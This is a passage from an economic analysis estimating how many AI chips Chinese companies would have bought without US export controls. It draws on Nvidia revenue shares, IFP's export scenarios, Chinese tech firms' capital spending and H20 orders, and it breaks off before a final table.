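On these figures, China kept about a fifth of Nvidia's sales until early 2025, while the most powerful AI chip it could legally buy was the H20. A year earlier, Kress had put China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue in the single digits.

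The two figures for fiscal 2024 can be reconciled. Kress's covers only data center revenue in the last quarter, while the annual figure covers all products and includes three quarters when the A800 and H800 were still on sale. If China accounted for 20% to 25% of data center revenue in those three quarters and 5% in the last, it spent $6.7 billion to $8.2 billion on data center products. The remaining $4 billion to $6 billion would be gaming chips and other products, which is plausible.

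The fiscal 2025 figure is harder to explain with chips that went to China. IFP cites an estimate that Nvidia produced 1 million H20s in 2024. At $13,000 each, the top of the reported price range, they would have brought in $13 billion. That leaves $12 billion of the revenue from customers based in China unexplained. If it all came from outside the data center business, Chinese customers would have had to buy nearly four fifths of the $15.3 billion in other products that Nvidia sold worldwide that year. Networking equipment and lesser data center chips could account for some of the gap.

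Resale probably explains much of the rest. Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the location of the buyer's headquarters. Chinese companies such as Lenovo sell servers and computers around the world, and an Nvidia chip in a Lenovo server bound for Europe would count as Chinese revenue if Lenovo bought the chip. Nvidia does not name any resellers or say how large this effect is for China, but it estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

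H20 sales account for even less of the fiscal 2026 figure. IFP puts them at $5.25 billion in the first half of the year, and a summary of the *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* gives about $50 million for the third quarter. Together, these amounts are a little over a quarter of the $19.7 billion.

The new method can also leave out chips that end up in China. A chip sold to a Singaporean company does not count as Chinese revenue even if smugglers later take it to China. Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting chips, is based in Singapore. According to *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026), Nvidia reported revenue for Singapore until it changed its method in 2025, and its accounting for sales there has since come under scrutiny. The Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting, but the focus of its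 inquiry is not public. Nvidia says it changed its method because headquarters give a better picture of where its revenue comes from.

None of these three shares belongs in the projection. The 1 million H20s made in 2024 had about as much compute as 150,000 H100s, or 6% of the Hopper compute Nvidia produced that year. Customers based in China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue over nearly the same period.

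### IFP's scenarios for 2026

The best-known use of the share method, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025), projects what would happen if the US allowed exports of the B30A. The B30A was a proposed chip for the Chinese market with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. IFP compares how much of the compute produced in 2026 would go to each country, so its results cover one year's additions, not total stocks.

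It assumes that American companies will produce chips equal to 6.89 million B300s in 2026, of which Nvidia will make 4.34 million, and that China will make 167,000 itself. The United States gets three quarters of the American chips that do not go to China, and its partners get the rest. In the conservative export scenario, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output:

*China: 0.26 × 4.34 million + 0.167 million ≈ 1.30 million*

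*United States: 0.75 × 6.89 million ≈ 5.17 million*

The American advantage is therefore 4.0 to 1. This assumes elastic supply, meaning chipmakers produce extra chips for China. If supply is inelastic and China's chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers, the advantage falls to 3.3 to 1.

| Scenario | American chips going to China | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
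|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | None | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, some smuggling | 4% of all planned output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative exports | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline exports | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive exports | 45% of all planned output | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

IFP's text gives 31% instead of 45% for the aggressive scenario with elastic supply. This looks like a slip, because 45% gives the published American advantage of 1.6, while 31% would give about 2.2. The 31% probably comes from the next step of the calculation. If chipmakers planned 100 chips and made 45 more for China, China's share would be 45 out of 145, or 31%.

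The output forecast has been fairly accurate so far. IFP based it partly on a projection that Nvidia would earn $154.7 billion from data center chips in fiscal 2026, and Nvidia later reported $162.4 billion. IFP's forecast for 2026 implies that Nvidia's output grows by 88%, which may be too low, since the company's data center revenue has more than doubled from a year earlier in each of the last two quarters. Higher output would hardly change the advantage in the export scenarios, because both countries' purchases rise with it. If American companies made 20% more chips than IFP assumed, the advantage would rise from 31 to 37 without exports but only from 4.0 to 4.1 in the conservative export scenario.

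The assumed shares are a bigger weakness. The 26% is China's share of all Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2022, including gaming. The 45% comes from a different industry, chipmaking equipment, where several manufacturers earned well over 40% of their 2024 revenue from China as Chinese companies stockpiled their tools. Companies stockpile when they expect to lose access, so this share is weak evidence about a world in which the US had never restricted chips. It is more relevant to IFP's question of how Chinese companies would react if the US suddenly opened a market it might close again. The aggressive scenario also requires Google and Amazon to sell their own chips to China or build large data centers there.

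In December 2025, IFP repeated the exercise for the H200. It assumed that China would spend the same amount but get 70% as much compute, because H200 clusters deliver about 70% as much 8-bit training performance per dollar as B300 clusters. It also included as much as $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some smuggled Blackwells. With unlimited H200 exports, the American advantage ranges from 4.0 down to 1.3 in 8-bit arithmetic, or from 6.7 down to 2.1 if AI companies make full use of the Blackwells' 4-bit speed, which the H200 lacks. IFP's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2 instead of 1.3.

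The 8-bit figure for the conservative scenario is 4.0 with the worse chip, the same as with the B30A. One reason is that the October study measured compute by total processing performance, which favors Blackwells and so makes the American total larger.

In the conservative scenario, China buys 1.13 million B300-equivalents in a single year, or roughly 2.8 million H100e when converted by 8-bit speed. That matches the worked example's total for all years through 2025 at the same 26% share. The earlier forecast of China's actual acquisitions in 2026 was about 800,000 H100e, including H200s that have mostly not arrived.

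Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no sales of data center processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia made the same assumption in August. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centers. A 26% share of that would have been $28 billion, more than customers based in China spent on all Nvidia products in all of fiscal 2025. At that quarterly rate, a full year would come to about $112 billion.

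## What Chinese companies could have paid for

Applying China's earlier share to later chip output assumes that Chinese companies had the money to keep up with a boom that American companies led. Chinese companies' capital spending is a check on that assumption. A company's chip purchases in a given year can't exceed its total capital spending, which also covers land, buildings, servers and other long-lived assets.

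### Capital spending since 2021

The table covers four internet companies that are among the largest buyers of AI chips in China. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | ByteDance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 1.7 | – | 15 without ByteDance |
| 2022 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | – | 9 without ByteDance |
| 2023 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 | – | 9.5 without ByteDance |
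| 2024 | 10 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 11 | 33 |
| 2025 | 17 | 11 | about 2 | 21 | 51 |
| 2026 | 17.5 (April to September) | 24 (January to September) | – | 23 (plan) | – |

The next table gives the same figures for the four largest American buyers.

| Year | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61 | 25 | 23 | 19 | 128 |
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 25 | 31 | 151 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 35 | 27 | 147 |
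| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 56 | 37 | 229 |
| 2025 | 131 | 91 | 83 | 70 | 375 |

In February 2026 the American companies were planning to spend about $650 billion that year.

Tencent's figures are the most reliable in the Chinese table. They come from its results for 2022 (Tencent (2023)), 2023 (Tencent (2024)) and 2025 (Tencent (2026)), and from 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) for this year. Alibaba's first three figures are for fiscal years that began in April. Its 2025 figure, about 120 billion renminbi (RMB) for AI and cloud infrastructure, covers the four quarters through September 2025, so it includes the last quarter of 2024. For ByteDance, which is private, the brokerage Zheshang Securities estimated 2024 spending at RMB 80 billion, and the *Financial Times* reported about RMB 150 billion for 2025 and a plan for RMB 160 billion in 2026.

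Chinese companies were already spending far less than American ones before the controls. In 2021, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 12% as much as the four American companies, and in 2023 they spent only 6%. With ByteDance included, the figure was 14% in both 2024 and 2025.

This is hard to reconcile with an influential claim by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he writes that before the controls, leading Chinese firms were "spending nearly as much on data center capital expenditures" as American ones. He concludes that without the controls, China might already be ahead in AI.

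Allen gives no figures for the claim, and it fails even on generous assumptions. If ByteDance spent as much as Alibaba in 2021, and we leave out Amazon because much of its spending went to warehouses, the Chinese companies still spent only about a third as much as Google, Microsoft and Meta. Allen may have been counting other Chinese companies too, such as the state-owned telecom operators, which invest heavily, but most of the operators' money went into phone and broadband networks.

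The gap in spending is about as large as the gap in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of AI compute and China 12%, so China had about 16% as much. The similarity suggests that China would have remained far behind the United States without the controls unless its companies had also spent much more. It doesn't prove that money explains the whole gap, because both countries have many other buyers and RAND's discussion of China's compute includes a large batch of Huawei chips that TSMC made in breach of the controls.

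### From spending to chips

The conversion from money to compute is:

*H100e = capital spending × share spent on accelerators ÷ price per H100e*

The share spent on accelerators is the least certain input, because companies rarely publish it. ByteDance reportedly plans to spend RMB 160 billion in 2026, including RMB 85 billion (53%) on AI processors. Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Minutes)* (2025) puts the operating part of Tencent's spending at RMB 12 billion of about RMB 13 billion, or 92%, in the third quarter of 2025. The operating part also covers ordinary servers and networking equipment, so the accelerator share must have been well below that. A range of 30% to 60% is reasonable.

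The right price to use is what buyers outside China paid, since Chinese companies would have paid about the same without the controls. An H100 cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 in 2024. Blackwell chips made compute cheaper in 2025. Nvidia's $162.4 billion of data center chip revenue in fiscal 2026, divided by IFP's figure for 2025 output, comes to about $22,000 per H100e. The reported price of a B300 implies a similar figure of $21,000.

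| | 2024, low | 2024, high | 2025, low | 2025, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $33 billion | $33 billion | $51 billion | $51 billion |
| Share spent on accelerators | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Price per H100e | $40,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 790,000 | 610,000 | 1.53 million |

Over the two years, the four companies could have bought between 0.9 million and 2.3 million H100e. Middle values (a 45% share and prices of $30,000 and $22,000) give about 1.5 million.

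A 26% share of world output over the same two years would be 2.6 million H100e, which is above the high estimate. At the middle prices, it would have cost about $62 billion, nearly three quarters of what the four companies spent on long-lived assets. A share of 13% to 20% fits the sales evidence better and comes to 1.3 million to 2.0 million H100e, which the companies' budgets could have covered.

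China as a whole could have spent more than the four budgets, because other companies buy chips too. CSIS notes that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023. That is about as much as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent on all long-lived assets in 2023. Some of the $9 billion was for gaming chips, but ByteDance and smaller buyers must have accounted for a good part of the rest.

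Capital spending also generally leaves out rented compute. When Tencent pays a Japanese cloud provider for access to B200s, most of the cost is an operating expense. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have spent some of that money on chips of their own. But the budgets had to cover Chinese-made accelerators as well as Nvidia's, so the 1.5 million H100e estimate covers purchases from all chipmakers. Adding Huawei's actual sales to it would count some of the money twice.

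Even with fixed budgets, the controls reduced what Chinese companies could buy, because an H20 cost about $77,000 per H100e. The same money would have bought about two and a half times as much compute at 2024 prices outside China, and three and a half times as much at 2025 prices. DeepSeek paid a similar premium. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company spent $1.63 billion on servers, with at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. Together these chips equal about 28,000 H100e, at roughly $59,000 each, which includes the rest of the server.

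### Whether scarce chips held spending down

The conversion assumes that the export controls didn't affect companies' budgets. If companies spent less because they couldn't get chips, the estimate of what they would have bought is too low.

The clearest case is Tencent in 2025. Early that year the company planned to spend about RMB 90 billion, according to Morningstar, but it spent RMB 79.2 billion, about 12% less than planned. Dataconomy's *Tencent slows spending due to lack of GPUs* (2025) reports that executives blamed "a change in terms of AI chip availability."

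Tencent could have more than tripled its capital spending by putting all its free cash flow into data centers and chips. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending and some other costs, was RMB 182.6 billion. It also spent HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) buying back its own shares, almost as much as it spent on long-lived assets.

The missing RMB 11 billion would have bought about 70,000 H100e if Tencent had spent it all on accelerators at 2025 prices. The full effect of the controls on Tencent's budget was probably larger, since the H20 was already the best Nvidia chip it could buy when it made its plan. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough chips for its own use but that the shortage was slowing the growth of its cloud business, Sun reported. Beijing was also discouraging purchases of American chips by then, so the US controls were not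 the only cause of the shortage.

Other companies were short of chips earlier, and customers would have paid to use more. Fortune (2024), citing The Information, reports that in June 2024 Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were making corporate customers with heavy workloads wait for capacity. Yang reports in *China's big tech boosts AI spending amid US limits* that Alibaba's AI servers were running at full capacity in the first half of that year.

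But the controls also raised some spending, because companies bought chips early when they expected a ban and paid more for each unit of compute. Adjusting observed budgets upward is therefore not enough to estimate what companies would have spent without the controls.

Tencent spent RMB 81.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025, even though Nvidia was selling almost no data center chips to China. Its executives said that they were adding compute through Chinese suppliers, and that limits on advanced chips were holding back every Chinese company, whether it rented compute abroad or built its own (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*).

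The surge shows that Tencent could have paid for much more in 2025, but not that it would have wanted to. Much of the new demand comes from WorkBuddy, an AI agent whose revenue grew more than fivefold between the second and third quarters of 2026. Higher prices also explain some of the increase in spending. Lau described equipment prices in 2026 and 2027 as high, and 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) lists rising component prices among the reasons for Alibaba's increase.

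### Evidence that money was limited

Tencent had cut its spending before the controls began. From January through September 2022 it spent RMB 12.4 billion, 43% less than in the same months of 2021, even though Nvidia could sell A100s to China for nearly all of that period. Tencent's revenue was falling slightly, and it was cutting back loss-making parts of its cloud business. Space War reported that the whole industry was suffering from the pandemic and Beijing's regulatory crackdown on internet companies.

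The following year is better evidence, because Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023. Microsoft raised its capital spending by about 40% that year. Tencent raised its spending by a third, to RMB 23.9 billion, but that was 4% of its revenue and less than it spent in 2021. Alibaba spent only about RMB 10 billion in the first half of the year. A worldwide shortage of Nvidia chips may have limited what both Chinese companies spent, but neither was building data centers on a scale close to that of American companies.

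One reason for caution was that AI and cloud services earned less in China. Even after growing 53%, Alibaba's AI cloud and computing business took in RMB 61 billion (about $9 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Amazon's cloud business had taken in $33 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

Price wars also kept AI revenue low. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* notes that Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97% and that ByteDance charged as little as $0.35 per million tokens, compared with an average of $5.63 for OpenAI's GPT-5. A company that charges so little has less reason to buy more data center chips from any supplier.

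Startups also had less money. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. In January 2026, people from Alibaba, Tencent and the AI developer Zhipu warned that China's AI industry lacked the resources to match OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). They also cited the chip controls, and one analyst suggested that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. These statements are weaker evidence than the companies' accounts, because executives have reasons to blame a shortage on somebody else's policy.

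Tencent's and Alibaba's accounts now show some strain. Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was negative RMB 69.1 billion, and the company went from RMB 58.2 billion in net cash to RMB 13.7 billion in net debt in three months. Large advance payments for compute caused most of this, and without them its free cash flow would have been positive. Alibaba had a cash outflow of RMB 34.5 billion in the same quarter, and it sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI investment. Neither company is close to running out of money. Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q4 2026 earnings summary* puts Alibaba's cash and liquid investments at RMB 521 billion in March. But spending at this rate uses up savings, whereas Tencent's 2025 budget left most of its cash flow untouched.

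American policy may soon reduce Alibaba's spending again. 饶 reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that changes in compute rules around the world might lead the company to lower its investment plan and its long-term targets for computing capacity. Wu was talking about future plans, but his statement is direct evidence that chip rules can change how much a company spends as well as what it gets for the money.

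The most quoted statement on the other side comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. In a July 2024 interview that CSIS quotes, he said that the ban on advanced chips held DeepSeek back, not a lack of money. There is little reason to doubt him about his own company. Its parent, High-Flyer, is a successful hedge fund that already had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had as many. But few other Chinese startups had a hedge fund to pay for their servers, and CSIS notes that even DeepSeek was reportedly seeking outside investors by early 2025. DeepSeek and High-Flyer spent an estimated $1.63 billion on servers over several years, about 5% of what the four large companies spent in 2024 alone. Tencent's cash flow is stronger evidence that large buyers could have afforded more.

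Without the controls, the four companies would probably have spent more in 2024 and 2025, but not several times more. Tencent's 12% shortfall is a reasonable minimum for the increase. A 50% increase seems a generous maximum, because AI products did not yet bring in much revenue and Alibaba and ByteDance would have had to respond much more strongly than Tencent's plan suggests. Raising the middle estimate of 1.5 million H100e by 12% to 50% gives 1.7 million to 2.3 million, or 17% to 23% of world output in those two years. Purchases by other Chinese companies would add to this total.

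### Idle data centers

Reports of unused chips seem to contradict the idea that Chinese companies wanted more. The historian Chris Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An earlier *MIT Technology Review* article applied the figure to newly built capacity, which is a much smaller claim because the new data centers held only part of the country's chips.

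Miller mainly blames poor management. State-owned firms, including telecom companies, invested heavily in data centers, often ran them badly, and built many that aren't stable enough to serve AI models at scale. An internet company that needs thousands of fast, well-connected chips can't make up for a shortage by renting a few hundred slow ones in each of several remote provinces. This explains how data centers could stand empty while Alibaba and ByteDance kept customers waiting.

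Weak demand is a more convincing explanation for the local governments and state-owned firms that built data centers before they had customers than for the large internet companies. Miller also suggests that the controls may have caused some of the waste by convincing China's leaders that AI chips were strategically important, which encouraged state-owned firms to buy chips they did not need. He calls the evidence for this weak.

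The idle capacity hardly affects the estimate from company budgets, which excludes spending by state-owned firms, but it matters more for any estimate of China's total purchases. If state-owned firms would have built the same data centers without the controls, they would have filled some of them with Nvidia chips, and those chips would count toward the counterfactual stock even if nobody used them.

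## What stockpiling and H20 orders show about demand

Chip orders are better evidence of what Chinese companies wanted than budgets, which only show what they could have paid for. A company that orders a chip commits money to a particular product at a known price. China's largest internet companies kept ordering Nvidia chips after October 2022, often for billions of dollars at a time.

These orders are an imperfect guide to what the same companies would have bought without the controls. The buyers often expected the US to ban the chip they were ordering, so they bought early. The controls also limited them to chips that Nvidia had weakened for China, and a company that wants a million H20s would not necessarily want a million H100s.

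### The A800 and H800 orders of 2023

In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips*. Of this, $1 billion was for delivery in 2023, including about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion was for 2024. The identified A800 orders come to about $1.7 billion, including almost 70,000 chips that ByteDance wanted in 2024. The rest of the $5 billion may have included H800s.

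The companies were stockpiling because they feared new US restrictions, but they also ordered early because they wanted to build their own language models after the release of ChatGPT. Nvidia responded to the report by saying that internet and cloud companies often order data center equipment many months in advance (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

When the new restrictions came in October, Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 but stood to lose more than $5 billion of orders for 2024, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). Nvidia had hoped to deliver some of the chips ordered for 2024 before the rule took effect in mid-November, but the US government applied it to the company immediately.

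The $4 billion for 2024 in the August report is probably part of the $5 billion in the later one, so together the two reports imply orders of about $6 billion over the two years, not $10 billion.

Actual deliveries were of a similar size. ChinaTalk counts 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives prices of roughly $10,000 to $15,000 for an A800 and $25,000 to $35,000 for an H800, which implies total spending of $4 billion to $6 billion. Buyers lost little compute per dollar by choosing these chips, because an A800 at $10,000 cost about $32,000 per H100e and an H800 cost about as much as an H100. The $5 billion of blocked orders would have bought about 160,000 H100e.

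### H20 sales from 2024 to April 2025

Chinese companies then spent far more on the H20, a much weaker chip. Epoch AI estimates that they imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in early 2024 and the April 2025 license requirement. That is about $12,000 per chip, using ChinaTalk's count of 1.5 million H20s.

Nvidia sold an estimated $17.9 billion of H20s in the five quarters through April 2025, but it has disclosed only part of this total. It reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the last of those quarters. The other $13.3 billion is an estimate for the first four, based on Epoch AI's assumption that H20s brought in about 13% of Nvidia's $102.3 billion in revenue from AI processors and servers.

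The 13% is partly a guess based on China's share of Nvidia's total revenue, but other figures support it. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's revenue from customers billed in China was $17 billion that fiscal year, which leaves a plausible $4 billion or so for gaming chips and other products.

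The H20 sales probably include money that companies had meant to spend on A800s and H800s in 2024, so adding the $5 billion of blocked orders to them would likely count some spending twice.

### The $16 billion of orders in early 2025

The Information reported that Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible US ban. IFP converted this to about 1.33 million chips at $12,000 each. That is almost as many H20s as Chinese companies received in total.

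Nvidia delivered only some of the H20s ordered. The US government told the company on April 9 that H20 exports to China needed a license, and gave it no grace period to sell its inventory. Nvidia (2025) reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next.

The following figures describe many of the same chips:

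| Amount | What it measures | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| At least $16 billion | Orders from January to March 2025 | Mostly the same chips as the next three amounts |
| $4.6 billion | H20 sales from late January to April 9 | Already in the $18 billion of total sales |
| $2.5 billion | Sales that Nvidia lost by late April | Part of the blocked orders |
| $8 billion | Sales that Nvidia expected to lose from May to July | Part of the blocked orders |
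| $4.5 billion | Nvidia's charge for unsold inventory and commitments to suppliers | The cost of supplying blocked orders, not extra sales |

The $4.6 billion, $2.5 billion and $8 billion add up to $15.1 billion, close to the reported $16 billion. The comparison is inexact because some of the chips Nvidia delivered in February may have been ordered in 2024. Adding every published figure, including the $18 billion of total sales, would give about $54 billion, but some of these figures overlap. Without the overlaps, the total is about $28 billion, made up of $18 billion of chips that Nvidia delivered and $10.5 billion that it could not deliver.

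Nvidia also had some orders for delivery after July. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress said the $4.5 billion charge accounted for them, but she did not give their value, which is hard to estimate from the charge. Nvidia first expected a $5.5 billion charge, then reduced it because it could reuse some materials. If H20s sold for twice what they cost to make, $5.5 billion of inventory and commitments would have become $11 billion of sales, barely more than the blocked orders through July. If the H20 was as profitable as Nvidia's other products, sales would have been about $19 billion.

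### Separating lasting demand from early buying

Pull-forward is buying early because a ban may be coming. It raises orders now and lowers them later without changing how many chips a company needs over the whole period. Suppose a company needs 100 chips every six months:

| | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company expects no ban | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The company expects a ban, but none comes | 180 | 20 | 100 |
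| The company expects a ban, and it comes | 180 | 0 | 90 |

An estimate of the company's demand from the first half alone would be 80% too high. Averaging both halves corrects this if no ban comes. If the ban comes, the average is slightly too low, because the company could not buy the last 20 chips it wanted.

The average can also be too high. If the company had bought 300 chips to last for a year and a half, averaging over one year would give 150 per half-year instead of 100. The better correction is therefore to divide the orders by the time they were meant to cover:

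*lasting demand per year = orders ÷ years of need that they cover*

The best evidence on that time for the H20 is KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a republished Nikkei Asia report. The three companies asked Nvidia for about 1 million H20s, roughly a full year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. They had begun preparing for a ban the year before. One source put these rush orders at more than $12 billion, most of which must also be included in the $16 billion.

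If all the orders from the first quarter of 2025 covered a year's needs, demand was about $15 billion to $16 billion a year. Multiplying that quarter's orders by four would give $64 billion, more than the total capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance in 2025.

However, some of the increase in H20 orders reflected lasting demand, and companies would have ordered more chips that spring even if nobody had expected a ban. Reuters had linked the surge to demand for DeepSeek's low-cost models, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. Tencent began adding DeepSeek to its messaging app WeChat in February 2025, which greatly increased its need for compute.

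H20 sales were also growing quickly before the rush, by about 50% a quarter according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*. If the $13.3 billion of sales in Nvidia's fiscal 2025 had followed that pattern, the last quarter would have brought in about $5.5 billion, and another 50% increase would have brought in $8.3 billion the next quarter. Nvidia sold, or would have sold without the license requirement, $7.1 billion that quarter, so orders were not visibly pulled forward relative to that trend.

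Sales probably would not have kept growing so fast, since sales of new products often grow quickly at first. If they had stayed at $5.5 billion a quarter, they would have come to $22 billion a year. That figure may be inflated, because the companies were already preparing for a ban in late 2024.

The 2023 episode suggests that growth in demand can outweigh the drop in later orders caused by buying early. The companies' spending at least doubled in 2024, from between $4 billion and $6 billion on A800s and H800s to about $13 billion on H20s. It should have fallen if they had already bought most of their 2024 chips.

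Events after the H20 ban are less informative. In July 2025, the US said it would allow sales again. Wu reports in *H20 Back in the Chinese Market* that Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, later that month. At $12,000 each, they would have sold for $3.6 billion. Paoli (2025) reports in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations, but the stock fell* that Nvidia estimated in August that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter. That is $8 billion to $20 billion a year, which fits the estimate of $15 billion reasonably well.

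Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licenses it received that August, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Beijing was discouraging purchases by then, so the low sales do not show that Chinese companies had all the chips they needed.

### What the weaker chips cost in compute

Chinese companies spent $18 billion on H20s and got only about 220,000 H100e, at roughly $80,000 per H100e. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the same money would have bought 600,000 to 720,000 H100s. The controls therefore deprived these buyers of about two thirds of the arithmetic performance they could have had, or 380,000 to 500,000 H100e, without reducing their spending.

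The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, however. It reads 4.0 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so each H20 counts as about 1.2 H100s on this measure.

| What $18 billion buys | Chips | Arithmetic (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (in H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s at $12,000 | 1.5 million | 220,000 | 1.8 million |
| H100s at $30,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
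| H100s at $25,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |

The H20s supplied two and a half to three times as much memory bandwidth as H100s would have for the same money. They also supply more bandwidth for the money than newer chips. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second, but it costs slightly more than an H100. A B200 reads 8 terabytes per second, twice as much as an H20, at about three times the price.

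Memory bandwidth matters most when a language model is writing its answer, because the chip rereads the model's parameters for every token. The chip can use each parameter it reads for several users' requests, so the arithmetic it does per byte depends on how many requests it handles together.

With 8-bit parameters, each byte read from memory requires one multiplication and one addition per request, so ten requests processed together need 20 operations per byte. In the time it takes to read one byte, an H20 can perform 74 operations and an H100 can perform 591. Both chips therefore spend most of their time waiting for memory, and the H20 is about 20% faster because it reads memory faster.

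As the number of requests grows, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit before the H100 does. The two chips are equally fast at about 44 requests, and beyond that the H100 is faster. But the H20 costs less than half as much, so it still generates more tokens per dollar up to about 100 requests. These numbers leave out the stored data for each conversation, which the chip also has to read from memory. Including it would generally favor the H20, especially for long conversations.

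The H20 has no such advantage in training or in processing a long prompt. In these tasks, a chip can work on thousands of tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. When it is, an H100 is almost seven times as fast as an H20 and does about three times as much work per dollar.

This explains why published comparisons of the H20 and H100 disagree. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, while KrASIA puts the H20 at 20% of the H100's inference performance. The first figure matches the ratio of the chips' memory bandwidth. The second is close to the ratio of their arithmetic performance, so it may describe inference with many requests at once.

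### Whether buyers would have spent the same on better chips

The estimate of 600,000 to 720,000 H100s assumes that Chinese companies would have spent the same $18 billion if they could have bought any chip. They might have spent less, since 220,000 H100s, at about $6 billion, would have matched the arithmetic performance of the H20s. But spending that little would make sense only if they had all the training capacity they wanted, which is hard to believe when Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were making customers wait for compute in 2024.

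Companies that bought H20s mainly to generate tokens would have needed 1.8 million H100s to match the H20s' memory bandwidth, at a cost of $45 billion to $54 billion. It is very unlikely that they would have spent that much. They could instead have processed more requests at once to make better use of the H100s' computing power, or used smaller models.

The reasons to think that Chinese companies would have spent more than $18 billion are stronger. Without the controls, the price of an H100e would have been about two thirds lower, and companies usually buy more of something when it becomes that much cheaper. But they would have had to buy nearly three times as many just to spend the same amount.

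Smuggling shows that some buyers wanted better chips enough to pay extra. At a black-market markup of 50% to 100%, an H100 would cost about $37,500 to $60,000, which is still less per H100e than an H20, so buyers who needed chips for training could get more for their money on the black market than from Nvidia even before the H20 ban. During the ban, the B200 was the most sought-after smuggled chip.

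Companies would also have spent less on servers if they had bought H100s instead of H20s. A 2023 SemiAnalysis estimate, cited by Epoch AI, prices eight H100s at $195,000 and a complete server at about $34,000 per chip, so the other parts cost roughly $75,000 per server. The 1.5 million H20s needed about 187,000 eight-chip servers, while 600,000 to 720,000 H100s would have needed only 75,000 to 90,000. If the other parts cost the same for both, companies would have saved $7 billion to $8 billion. The real saving would probably have been smaller, since an H20 server can use cheaper networking equipment, but companies could have spent some of it on more chips.

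On balance, equal spending is a cautious assumption for companies that were short of training compute and a reasonable one for the rest.

### The demand that these orders support

Chinese companies spent about $13.3 billion on H20s between February 2024 and January 2025. Without the controls, the same money would have bought about 440,000 H100e at $30,000 each, the middle price for 2024. The estimate for the next year is less certain because it depends on how much of the early 2025 buying would otherwise have happened later. The table uses the 2025 price of $22,000 per H100e.

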